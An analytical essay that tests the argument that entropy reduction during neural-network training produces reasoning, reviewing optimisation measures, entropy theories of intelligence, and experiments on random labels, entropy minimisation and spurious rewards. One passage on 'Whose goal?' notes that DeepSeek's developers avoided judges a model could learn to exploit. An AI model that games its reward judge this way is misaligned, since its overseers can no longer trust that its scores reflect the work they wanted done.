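A process that reaches a state in the top 1/1,024 of possible states has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so this is 2 bits of optimisation.

The second law does not limit this measure as it limits physical entropy, because the measure uses a ranking. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved. Forcing it into the right position means getting rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps as a photon sent into space. Nobody cares about the photon, so the result ranks higher even though total physical entropy has not fallen. Someone who cared equally about every variable in the universe, including the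 waste heat, could not optimise anything.

The number of bits depends on what would have happened without the optimiser. Suppose exactly one string of 20 tokens counts as the right answer to a problem. Producing that string takes about 312 bits compared with picking each token at random from 50,000, but only 2 bits compared with a pre-trained model that already succeeds one time in four. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that choosing this baseline is the whole problem. In the argument from entropy reduction, the choice affects how much of the optimisation is attributed to reinforcement learning. Training as a whole exerts a great deal of optimisation relative to random tokens, but reinforcement learning, measured against the pre-trained model, adds only a little to what the model had learned from human text.

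Critics in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the measure ignores how hard the search is. One compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success counts for 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce either one. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song in MP3 format. Many more outputs qualify, so success counts for fewer bits, although the task seems far harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. He said it would be the harder task for somebody who could only try random outputs and be told whether each was right or wrong.

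That is a fair defence of the score as a measure of results, but it also means that a high score is not enough to show intelligence, let alone reasoning. Another reader gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer the world into states that Einstein could not reach, but he is no cleverer than before. Yudkowsky also defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, so the number of bits in a single domain is not enough to show intelligence by his definition either.

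*The ground of optimization* (Flint 2020) instead defines optimisation by how a process behaves along the way. It describes an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. A ball in a valley qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom even if someone nudges it. So does a tree, which grows back after losing a branch. Billiard balls in motion do not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that has escaped.

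Flint's main computing example is gradient descent. A short program finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly moving it in the direction that lowers an error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the program still reaches the root. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint's claim that any number will work as the guess is not quite right, because a negative guess leads to the negative root, and with his step size a guess of 100 makes the program overshoot further at every step. But he accepts that every basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to the target, is limited.

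Training the one-weight network fits this definition. If someone changes the weight from 0.484 to 0.9 during training, further training moves it back toward 0.5. If they make the same change after training, nothing corrects it, and the network outputs 1.8 for an input of 2. Flint makes the same distinction for larger systems, saying that a network that identifies faces in a single pass is an AI system but not an optimising system.

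A model that writes a chain of thought is a harder case. If someone inserted a wrong line into its chain of thought, and the model detected the error and still reached the right answer, the model and its text together would show some of the robustness that Flint asks for. Low training loss does not guarantee this, so researchers would have to test for it by altering the text.

These definitions don't always agree, and the research group Dovetail says the terminology around optimisation is not yet settled. For Yudkowsky, an unlikely good result is enough to count as optimisation. Flint requires recovery from disturbance, but his definition sets no threshold for how much smaller the target set must be than the basin.

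### A second law of learning

The physicist Vitaly Vanchurin offers what looks like a direct proof that learning reduces entropy. Vanchurin (2020), in *Towards a theory of machine learning*, states a "second law of learning". The total entropy $S$ of a learning system never increases during learning and stays constant once the system reaches equilibrium:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \le 0$$

Entropy decreases during learning, whereas under the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. The two are consistent because a learning system is open, so its entropy can flow out.

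The entropy in this law measures spread over the states of the neurons (activations, in this report's terms), not over the weights. Vanchurin assumes an observer knows the network's average loss but not how it was trained. He picks the most spread-out distribution over neuron states consistent with that loss. As learning lowers the average loss, fewer states remain likely and the entropy shrinks. At equilibrium, the entropy splits into a part that depends only on a kind of temperature and a part he calls the complexity of the network. Under his "first law", a small change in the loss is proportional to the sum of the changes in these two parts.

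Vanchurin argues that the entropy should fall as the loss falls, but his derivation relies on approximations that he calls very rough. He tested the theory on two small networks, one with a single hidden layer and one with two, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The losses and the complexity developed as he had predicted. These results are encouraging but fall far short of establishing a law for all learning systems.

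Vanchurin also defines an entropy over the weights and biases (adjustable numbers that each unit adds to its sum). In his model this entropy falls during learning too, but he proposes that the best design is the one that reduces this entropy the least, because a wider spread of weights leaves more room to find new solutions.

### The high-entropy advantage

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that, among networks that fit their training data equally well, higher entropy can go with better performance on new data. The study treats each weight and bias as the position of an atom, and the training loss as the energy of the whole collection. It uses molecular simulation methods to explore the possible weights within fixed limits. For each level of training loss, it estimates how much of the weight space belongs to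 networks with a given score on new data. Entropy here is the logarithm of that volume.

This let them compare two kinds of network with the same training loss. One is the typical network at that loss, the kind that takes up most of the space, and the other is the kind that ordinary training finds. In most of their tests, ordinary training meant stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. They tuned the settings for ordinary training, then repeated it between 40 and 200 times for each main comparison.

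| Task | Training examples | Adjustable numbers | High-entropy networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two spirals of points apart | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Clearly better |
| Predicting house prices | 730 | 6,661 | Clearly better |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | Better, about 76% correct against 68% |
| Predicting a property of polymers from their written formulas | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or about equal |

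The digit figures are for a training loss of about 0.04. With 250 test images, the difference is about 20 more correct answers. As a check, Yang and colleagues let a simulated network drift slowly toward equilibrium, and its accuracy rose toward 76%. Part of that rise could have come from a falling loss, so they also looked only at moments when the loss was between 0.04 and 0.041, and found that accuracy still rose over time.

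High entropy goes with good performance on new data only among networks that fit the training data. When the training loss is high, most of the space consists of networks that guess at random and get about 10% of digits right. Fitting the data rules out almost all of these, and the networks that do well on new data take up the largest region of what remains. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network needs fewer neurons to encode a simple rule, so the others can vary freely and the rule takes up more space. This fits Mingard's finding that random weights favour simple functions.

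Lower weight entropy therefore can't serve as the measure of what training achieves in the argument from entropy reduction. A training method that always reached the same narrow set of weights would remove more entropy than one that ranged over a large region with the same loss, but in these experiments the better networks were in the larger region.

It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. The polymer task used a language model trained on chemical formulas, but only its small final part was adjustable, and it had to predict a number rather than write text. The advantage also shrank as networks got wider. On another spiral task, with 250 training points, Yang and colleagues compared networks 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 units wide, training them with the optimiser Adam because SGD did much worse. The advantage had disappeared at 1,000 units, where the network had just over a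 million adjustable numbers.

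## The argument from order to reason, premise by premise

No published work appears to set out the whole argument from entropy reduction, although its parts turn up in many places. As a reconstruction, it runs:

1. A network's weights start out random.
2. Training pursues a goal, such as a low loss or a high reward.
3. By pursuing that goal, training puts the weights in order.
4. Order that comes from the pursuit of a goal is reason, or gives rise to reason.
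5. Therefore the trained weights reason.

Step 1 is true, although the network's design and the scale of its starting weights already favour simple functions. Step 3 is harder to defend if "order" means low entropy. Training can raise the entropy of the weights, and the trained file may need a longer description than the random file it replaced. Vanchurin offers the most direct support for step 3, but his law is mainly about activations and rests on rough approximations.

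A defender can drop entropy and define ordered weights as weights that give a low loss. Step 3 is then true of every successful training run. But step 4 has to use "order" in the same sense, and it isn't obvious why weights that give a low loss should amount to reason. Much of the argument's appeal comes from reading "order" as something grander in step 4 than in step 3.

The conclusion should also be corrected to say that the trained network reasons when it is running, not that its weights reason. The phrase "gives rise to" in step 4 is compatible with this correction, but it could mean "always" or "sometimes". If goal-directed ordering only sometimes gives rise to reason, we can't conclude from it that neural networks reason. Step 4 therefore has to hold generally, or at least under conditions that networks meet.

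### Theories that tie intelligence to entropy

Published support for step 4 comes mostly from theories of intelligence, a broader notion than reasoning. *HE-SNR* (2026), a paper on training models for programming tasks, comes closest to joining steps 3 and 4. It describes training as "a continuum of entropy reduction" and proposes that a model's output entropy tends to settle near the natural logarithm of some whole number $k$. A model that divides its probability evenly among $k$ candidates has exactly that entropy, so under this hypothesis training gradually shortens the list of candidates.

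This differs from step 4, though it sounds similar, because according to the paper, the models that reason best in logical tasks should be those that keep more candidates open, provided the candidates are valid. A model with $k = 1$ may only have memorised a continuation. A large $k$ is not enough to show complex reasoning either, since a good model also spreads its guesses over all ten digits when a text contains arbitrary ones, such as random ID numbers.

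Kovach (2014), in *The Computational Theory of Intelligence*, describes intelligence as a process that records events, predicts new ones and uses its errors to update its memory. He models the process as a mapping from inputs to outputs and requires each output to converge on the intended one. The probability of the intended output then approaches 1, so the entropy of the mapping approaches 0.

Step 4 requires inferring something like success from low entropy, but Kovach's derivation runs in the other direction. He calls the fall in entropy necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, and he points out that an arbitrary but consistent mapping would meet his definitions even though it would be pure memorisation. His demonstration has a similar gap. A program sorted 300 data points into groups by searching for the grouping with the lowest entropy, and ended with an error rate of 8.3%. But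 entropy alone would have favoured groups with only one member, because they have no spread, so the program also had to avoid such groups.

*The Nature of Intelligence* (Barco Jie You, 2023) defines intelligence as a series of processes that minimise a system's entropy by connecting sets of data. Suppose there are four animals and four names, all equally common. If the names have nothing to do with the animals, the pair has an entropy of 4 bits, 2 for the animal and 2 for the name. Once each animal has its own name, knowing one tells you the other, and the entropy of the pair falls to 2 bits. The essay treats translation in the same way, as a connection between the words of two languages. However, a dictionary that swapped the words for "cat" and "dog" would lower the entropy by the same amount as a correct one.

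You's essay extends the idea to chemistry. Hydrogen and oxygen gas have more possible arrangements than the water they form, so the essay counts the formation of water as an early intelligent process, followed by life and the human brain. It also concludes that the total entropy of the universe stays constant, because intelligent processes offset spontaneous ones. This contradicts the second law of thermodynamics. The water example also doesn't fit the essay's own division between the two kinds of process. Intelligent processes are supposed to consume energy, but burning hydrogen releases it, and the heat raises the entropy of the surroundings by more than the entropy lost in forming water.

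A more cautious paper, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), suggests that evolution lowers the entropy of living things taken together, and that this is plausibly linked to intelligence. It adds that the parts of a system can become more varied while the system as a whole gets better at predicting its environment, as with the complex nervous systems of primates. So even on this view, a system can predict better without becoming more ordered internally.

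The most developed theory is that of Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*. It measures how much a system raises the probability of outcomes that are rare but valid:

$$I = \frac{P(V) - \delta}{\delta}$$

Here $V$ is a set of rare and valid outcomes, $\delta$ is their probability if the system does nothing, and $P(V)$ is their probability when the system acts. If a valid outcome would happen once in 1,000 tries on its own, and a system produces it half the time, the system's score is 499.

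A gas left to itself scores 0, and a simple feedback controller scores between 1 and 99. Chattopadhyay estimates about $6 \times 10^{13}$ for GPT-5 and $5 \times 10^{14}$ for an expert human writer. For both estimates, he starts from a rough count of $5 \times 10^{21}$ interpretable English sentences, supposes that ten million of them are of very high quality, and assumes that the expert always produces one of those. For GPT-5, he compares the entropy of its prose, 0.74 bits per character, with 0.77 for books from the Gutenberg collection. The difference is 3 bits over 100 characters, so he divides the human score by eight. This lowers GPT-5's score because its prose has lower entropy, although nobody judged its sentences for the estimate.

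Chattopadhyay says that entropy and his measure need not rise and fall together. Raising a language model's temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more probable. This increases the output entropy but tends to produce nonsense, while a low temperature gives valid but generic text. He predicts that his measure peaks somewhere in between. Computing it requires an external test of validity, such as a proof checker for mathematics or a set of tests for a program.

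A high score shows that a system has made something very unlikely happen, but it does not show that the system did so by reasoning. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the scale to measure reasoning. A Maxwell's demon that lowers the entropy of a gas by $10^{-19}$ joules per kelvin scores about $10^{3146}$, far above any human writer, although it only sorts molecules.

### Keeping options open

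Another theory links intelligent behaviour to an increase in entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, consider all the paths that a physical system could take from its present state over some period $\tau$. The entropy of these paths, $S_c$, is high when many different futures are open. They then imagine a force that pushes the system toward states from which more futures are open:

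$$F = T_c \nabla S_c$$

The constant $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) gives a simpler formulation of the principle, in which all available future paths are equally probable, so a move that leads to six of them is three times as likely as one that leads to two.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems under this force without programming in the particular goals that the systems reached. A particle in a box moved to the centre, where it was farthest from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it upright, a position from which the pole could easily swing anywhere else. The other two simulations copied tests that researchers use on animals. In one, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside. In the other, two discs in separate compartments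 pulled an object within reach by pushing down together on the two ends of a string.

Kappen (2013) disputes the explanation in a *Comment* on the paper, arguing that the force should be zero in the two simpler examples. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies added at each step, so if random noise is equally strong everywhere, the total is the same for every starting point. For example, someone who tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right adds 1 bit per step, so ten steps add 10 bits wherever the walk begins. Because the starting points don't differ in entropy, no force pushes the walker in either direction. Kappen grants that the two animal tests might escape this objection if part of each system was hidden from view, but says the original paper does not mention this condition.

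Even if the simulations work as described, they don't show that intelligence raises entropy in general, because the theories use entropies of different things. The balanced pole stays in a narrow range of positions, which is a kind of order, because more futures are open from there. So the same behaviour can lower one entropy and raise another. Good reasoning also often rules out options. Someone who works out that only one key can fit a lock has fewer possibilities to consider.

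In an essay for Edge, *Intelligence As a Property*, Wissner-Gross argues that scientists should stop treating intelligence as a static property, because a process that maximises future freedom of action can exist only over time. If he is right, the original conclusion that the trained weights reason can't be correct as stated, since a file of weights on a disk is not a process.

### Crystals, refrigerators, balls and seedlings

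Step 4 is a general claim, so a single case of goal-directed ordering without reason refutes it. Some familiar examples of order are weak counterexamples because they may not involve a goal. When salt water evaporates, ions moving at random settle into a regular grid. No one thinks the crystal reasons, but a defender can answer that it has no goal, so step 4 doesn't apply to it. A defender can say the same about a ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl.

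But if gradient descent has a goal, it is hard to deny that the ball has one too, because gradient descent lowers the loss much as gravity lowers the ball. A damaged crystal in a suitable solution can even grow back a missing corner. *The ground of optimization* counts a ball in a valley as an optimising system. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, accepts that anything with an attractor, a state it tends to move toward, counts as an optimiser, though it calls simple cases boring. If tending toward some state is enough to have a goal, the ball and the crystal do count against step 4.

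The defender therefore needs a stricter notion of a goal. One candidate is what Flint calls retargetability, which means that a tiny change can give a system a new target. No tiny change to a ball will make it roll somewhere else, but changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different place. Training is retargetable because reversing one sign in the program would make it raise the loss instead of lowering it.

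A refrigerator, however, has a goal that its designers gave it. Its owner can change the target temperature with a slight turn of a dial, and it recovers when someone leaves the door open for a minute. It also removes a lot of entropy. Freezing a kilogram of water lowers the water's entropy by about 1,220 joules per kelvin, or $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ bits. A file of a trillion 16-bit weights contains $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so no reordering of the file could remove even a trillionth as much. Yet a refrigerator reasons no more than a thermostat does, so it counts against step 4 on any reading that allows the goal to come from a designer.

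One reply is that a refrigerator orders its contents, whereas training orders the network itself, which later acts. This difference matters, but step 4 still fails for the one-weight network. That network started with a random weight, and training toward a goal lowered its weight entropy, so it meets every condition in the argument even though it can only multiply by 0.5.

A seedling is more like an animal, since it adjusts its own body to its surroundings. When light comes from one side, a growth hormone builds up on the shaded side, the cells there grow longer, and the shoot bends toward the light. If someone turns the pot, the shoot bends back toward the light. Bending helps the plant get the light it needs to make sugar, and natural selection may give it a goal that a crystal lacks. So saying that the seedling has no goal isn't enough to exclude it.

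A seedling's response to coloured light shows that it reacts to something that usually accompanies a good reason for bending, not to the reason itself. In most seedlings, blue light triggers the bending and red light does almost nothing, even though red light is very good for photosynthesis. Such a seedling will bend toward a blue light too faint to feed it, but not toward a red light that could.

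### Whose goal?

The examples also show that "the pursuit of a goal" is ambiguous. The goal of training could belong to the designers, the loss function or the network.

The designers certainly want a model that answers questions well and that people will pay for. But pre-training lowers a loss that measures how well the network predicts text, which is different from meeting those goals. In reinforcement learning, the training objective can also differ from the designers' goals, which is why DeepSeek's developers avoided judges that a model could learn to exploit.

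The direction of training is set by the program, not the loss function, and the program could raise the loss as easily as lower it. When people say that training "tries" to lower the loss, they are describing what the whole system of computer, program and data tends to do. Flint thinks this is the right level of description, and that asking which part does the optimising is often as pointless as asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He suspects that people expect an intention behind optimisation because they project their view of their own minds onto the world, though he leaves open whether optimisation requires one.

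On this view, the goal belongs to the training set-up, and the network is no longer part of that set-up once training ends. During training, the program changes the network. The update rule raised the one-weight network's weight from 0.1 to 0.42; the network didn't raise it in order to halve numbers better.

A finished network may still have a goal of its own in a modest sense if it recovers from errors inserted into its chain of thought and reaches the right answer. But we cannot infer this from the goal of training, and attributing a goal to the network must not become an empty claim. *Defining optimization* warns that any outcome can be described as what the system was optimising for. By that standard, billiard balls would have had the goal of stopping exactly where they stopped.

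This ambiguity seriously weakens the original argument. Step 2 is true if the goal belongs to the designers or to the training set-up. Step 4 is most plausible if the goal belongs to the thing that is supposed to reason, because people who reason are trying to work something out. The conclusion doesn't follow if "goal" changes its meaning between the two steps, and if it keeps the meaning that makes step 2 true, the refrigerator is a counterexample to step 4.

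### A repaired version

The best way to repair the argument is to stop treating order as the source of reason and ask what a network must do to succeed:

1. Training adjusts a network until it does well on a set of problems.
2. The trained network also succeeds on varied new problems.
3. Success on those new problems requires tracking what supports what.
4. A system that reaches its conclusions by tracking what supports what is reasoning.
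5. So the trained network reasons when it solves those problems.

Tracking what supports what means changing a conclusion when its support changes and keeping it when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a network reads that all the boxes in the cellar are locked and that this box is in the cellar. It should conclude that the box is locked, and it should conclude the same if "garage" replaces "cellar" in both premises. If all the boxes in the cellar are locked but this box is in the attic, it should answer that it can't tell. A network that had only learned to answer "locked" whenever it saw the word "all" would get this last problem wrong.

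The repaired version excludes the other cases too. The crystal and the ball solve no problems. The refrigerator controls only one temperature. The one-weight network can give correct answers for new numbers if halving is the right rule, but its problems are all of one kind, and a pair of gears could do the same. The repaired version also excludes Kovach's memoriser, which has no basis for answering a new problem.

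The argument now depends heavily on premise 3. Success on new problems doesn't by itself show that a network tracks support, because the new problems may share a misleading cue with the old ones. The chance of guessing all 20 answers correctly on a yes-or-no test is about one in a million, but a network could also get them right by relying on the cue. The problems have to vary in ways that separate the cue from the support, and it is hard to be sure that a test has removed every shortcut.

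A theorem by Chattopadhyay looks as if it might prove something like premise 3. It covers a system that simulates possible futures, its own actions included, and it limits the score such a system can reach:

$$I \le (\alpha - 1)\Phi$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest factor by which the system can raise the probability of a future, and $\Phi$ is the share of rare and valid futures that its internal model correctly identifies. If a system can raise probabilities at most a hundredfold and its model identifies half of those futures, its score can't exceed 49.5. But the theorem assumes that the system doesn't raise the probability of any valid future its model has missed. This assumption largely builds in the need for a good model, so the theorem doesn't rule out a network that gets right answers in some other way, such as by following a cue.

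Premise 4 fits the view that reasoning is a response to reasons, but Boghossian would reject it because a system could track support without taking anything to support anything else. Broome would ask whether the conclusion seems right to the network. The repaired argument can therefore establish reasoning only in a fairly undemanding sense, although many critics do not accept even that.

Entropy appears nowhere in the repaired version, and adding it would not help, because starting from the same uncertainty, settling on a wrong answer removes as much entropy as settling on the right one. If eight answers are equally likely, settling on any of them removes 3 bits. *Consciousness As Entropy Reduction (Short Version)* (2025), which presents a theory of conscious experience, suggests that the brain changes its probabilities in the direction that lowers entropy fastest. With two possibilities,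 this favours the more likely one, so somebody who was 51% sure of something would become certain of it without learning anything new.

The order that matters is in the problems. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out, an intelligent being in a completely random world would not need to learn anything. A network can learn which boxes are locked only because some facts bear on others. Its success depends on how well it matches those connections, and orderly weights can match them badly.

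Good reasoning can also leave more entropy than bad reasoning. If a theorem has four valid proofs, a mathematician who might give any of them with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits over proofs, while a student who has memorised one of them has none. *HE-SNR* and Chattopadhyay can both allow for this, but only because they count valid possibilities, and their entropy formulas don't determine which possibilities are valid. A network that reliably solves a problem with a single right answer must have low output entropy on it, but the low entropy is a result of its success.

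## Experiments that separate lower entropy from better reasoning

If low output entropy is a result of success, not a cause of it, researchers should be able to get one without the other. They have done so several times, usually while studying something else.

### Memorising random labels

In the best-known case, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several image-recognition networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images with a class picked at random, so a picture of a frog might have the label "truck", and kept the training settings the same. Because a picture now gave no clue to its own label, they expected training to fail or slow down a great deal. It took only slightly longer, and the networks learned nearly every label.

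| Network | Adjustable numbers | Random labels: accuracy on training images | Random labels: accuracy on new images | True labels: accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

Guessing would get 10% of new images right. The networks trained on random labels had learned nothing about how to label them.

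By the measures discussed earlier, though, training created a great deal of order. A label picked at random from ten classes carries $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all must hold that information in its weights, which comes to about a tenth of a bit per weight for Inception. If the network starts by spreading its probability evenly over the ten classes, its output entropy falls from 3.32 bits per training image to almost nothing. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same total, since only one of the $10^{50{,}000}$ possible ways to label the images matches every label. But a network that fits the true labels perfectly gets exactly the same figures, and the two can be told apart only by testing them on new images.

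Step 2 of the argument, that training pursues a goal, is as true with random labels as with real ones, since the program lowered the loss to nearly zero in both cases. The network trained on random labels is therefore a counterexample to step 4, the general claim that order from the pursuit of a goal is reason or gives rise to it. It is a better counterexample than the refrigerator because the argument is about trained neural networks. The repaired argument requires success on new problems, which excludes this network.

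Not every set-up can memorise random labels. AlexNet failed to learn them when Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A network trained on random labels can also learn something about the images themselves. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. Training on random labels sometimes helped with the later training and sometimes hurt it.

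Why the same networks do well with true labels is still an open question. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the classical answer, that a network can represent only fairly simple patterns, cannot be right if the network can also fit random labels. Mingard's finding that random weights favour simple functions is compatible with this, because a network with that bias can still learn a complicated function when the data require one. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks learned the pattern in the rest and memorised the random ones.

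### Training a model to be confident

Language models allow a more direct test because researchers can train them only to lower their output entropy. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own solutions to problems, without checking whether those solutions were correct. One method used gradient descent to directly lower the entropy of the model's token probabilities along each solution. Another used reinforcement learning to give a higher reward to solutions to which the model assigned higher probability, or to those it wrote with less uncertainty at each token.

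Removing entropy can raise or lower a model's score, depending on how often the answer it favours is right. Suppose a model faces 100 problems with two possible answers each, and on every problem gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Its output entropy is 0.97 bits per problem. Training then removes all of this entropy by making the model always give the answer it already favoured. If that answer is right for 60 of the problems, the expected score rises from 52 to 60. If it is right for only 40, the expected score falls from 48 to 40, although the entropy falls by the same amount.

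On a 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the entropy reward did about as well overall as ordinary reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples. It did better on the programming test LeetCode and the mathematics tests Minerva and AMC. The same training did little for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size. The model's score on one mathematics test rose from 40.6% to at most 42.2%, whereas reinforcement learning with an answer key raised it to 52.0%. On Minerva, all the entropy methods lowered its score, from 22.4% to about 19%.

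The method barely helped Qwen predict how a person would respond to a new situation, given statements about that person's values. Accuracy rose from 65.9% to at most 66.3%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method works when a model's confidence correlates with correctness, which depends on what the model learned in pre-training.

They also lowered entropy without changing any weights. While the model ran, a few gradient steps adjusted its scores for the possible next tokens until the distribution was narrower. The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 44.2% to 46.4% for a Qwen model and from 19.6% to 21.7% for Llama. Since the weights stayed the same, this can't have taught either model any mathematics. More strikingly, they claim that a 32-billion-weight Qwen model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on the main problems of SciCode, a test of scientific programming, by 10.7% to 9.2%.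 But scores on that test move in steps of about 1.5 points, which suggests that Qwen's lead was a single problem.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports similar gains from one unlabelled example and ten training steps. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports improvements in several model families, so the Llama result may not hold for every version of the method. However, its largest gains were for Qwen mathematics models that scored near zero before training because they often failed to follow the instructions. Such models can gain many points by learning to present their answers properly.

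Training a model to raise its entropy can also improve its score. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, repeated an earlier experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only to raise its output entropy, using one question and no reward for right answers. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 39.8% to a peak of 63.8% after 60 steps. Agarwal and colleagues note that this kind of training eventually collapses, so it does not produce steady improvement. But since raising entropy can also improve the score of a model from the same family, it is hard to attribute better reasoning to lower entropy.

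These experiments trained the models directly to reduce entropy, so steps 2 and 3 hold by design if "order" means low output entropy. Step 4 still fails on Llama and on the values task. It may seem to hold on Qwen, but only because Qwen's most likely answers before this training were often good.

### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning also lowers output entropy, although it rewards only right answers. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming. In every run without measures to keep output entropy up, it dropped sharply at the start and then sank toward zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy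 came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

The two quantities followed a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy, $H$ is the average output entropy per token in natural-log units, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and its data. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, accuracy would be 16% at an entropy of 1, 37% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. Accuracy can't go higher than that because entropy can't be negative. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve for the same model.

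Entropy predicts reasoning performance very well over the course of a training run, which is the strongest experimental support for linking lower entropy to better reasoning. But both change as training goes on, so the curve alone doesn't show whether the fall in entropy causes the gain. The mathematics of the update suggests a different explanation. Rewarding an answer that is already likely lowers entropy, whereas rewarding a rare answer raises it. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9. As training raises the right answer's probability to 0.5, output entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. When that probability reaches 0.9, entropy is back at 0.47 bits, so the model has gone from usually wrong to usually right with no net change in entropy.

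Entropy fell in the actual runs because the rewarded answers were mostly ones the models already found likely. This improved the models at first but left them with few new solutions to try. Cui and colleagues therefore restrained the updates that lower entropy most. Results published in the *Recipe* documentation for verl, an open-source training library, show that their better method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B from 45.8% to 52.2%. Its score on the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 21.8% to 36.8%. The average gain for a model with 7 billion weights was only 2 points.

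*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. According to *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), output entropy tends to be higher at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks or corrects its own work. If so, removing entropy everywhere could damage some of the behaviour that looks most like reasoning.

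Cui and colleagues don't claim that their curve is universal, since other training methods and models have produced different patterns. Where it holds, it doesn't challenge step 2, but it gives little support to step 4. The goal of training was a high reward, and the fall in entropy was a side effect that eventually hindered it.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by the usual reinforcement learning method, but replaced the reward for a right answer with worse signals. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

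| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the untrained model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular, since a virtual coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

When a coin toss decided the reward, every attempt had the same chance of being rewarded, so the reward favored no kind of answer. The model still solved about 107 more problems out of 500. Its score also rose when wrong answers were rewarded, the opposite of what the test measures. Shao and colleagues suggest that this second result is less surprising because wrong answers are often close to the right one and follow from mostly sound working.

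The gains were mostly absent in other model families and on newer problems. With wrong or random rewards, models from the Llama family and from OLMo, a family with open training data, scored about the same as before or worse. On the 2025 AIME problems, which were written after all the models' training data was collected, even Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score changed by only −0.4 to +4.5 points with rewards other than those for correct answers. Rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

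Part of the explanation is that this model already tended to write Python code when solving problems. Before the training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code. If the model had used code every time, with the same accuracy as before, its score would have risen from 49.4% to 60.9% without learning any new mathematics. This estimate is rough because the questions it had answered without code may have been harder.

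Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by making models begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. A habit that helps one model can harm another, so strengthening a model's usual behavior is not a general way to improve reasoning.

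Random rewards can strengthen a habit because the training method uses clipping. To keep training stable, clipping stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never stops its rise. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often on average, but the limit favours those that were already likely. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady gains disappeared, and results varied by chance from run to run.

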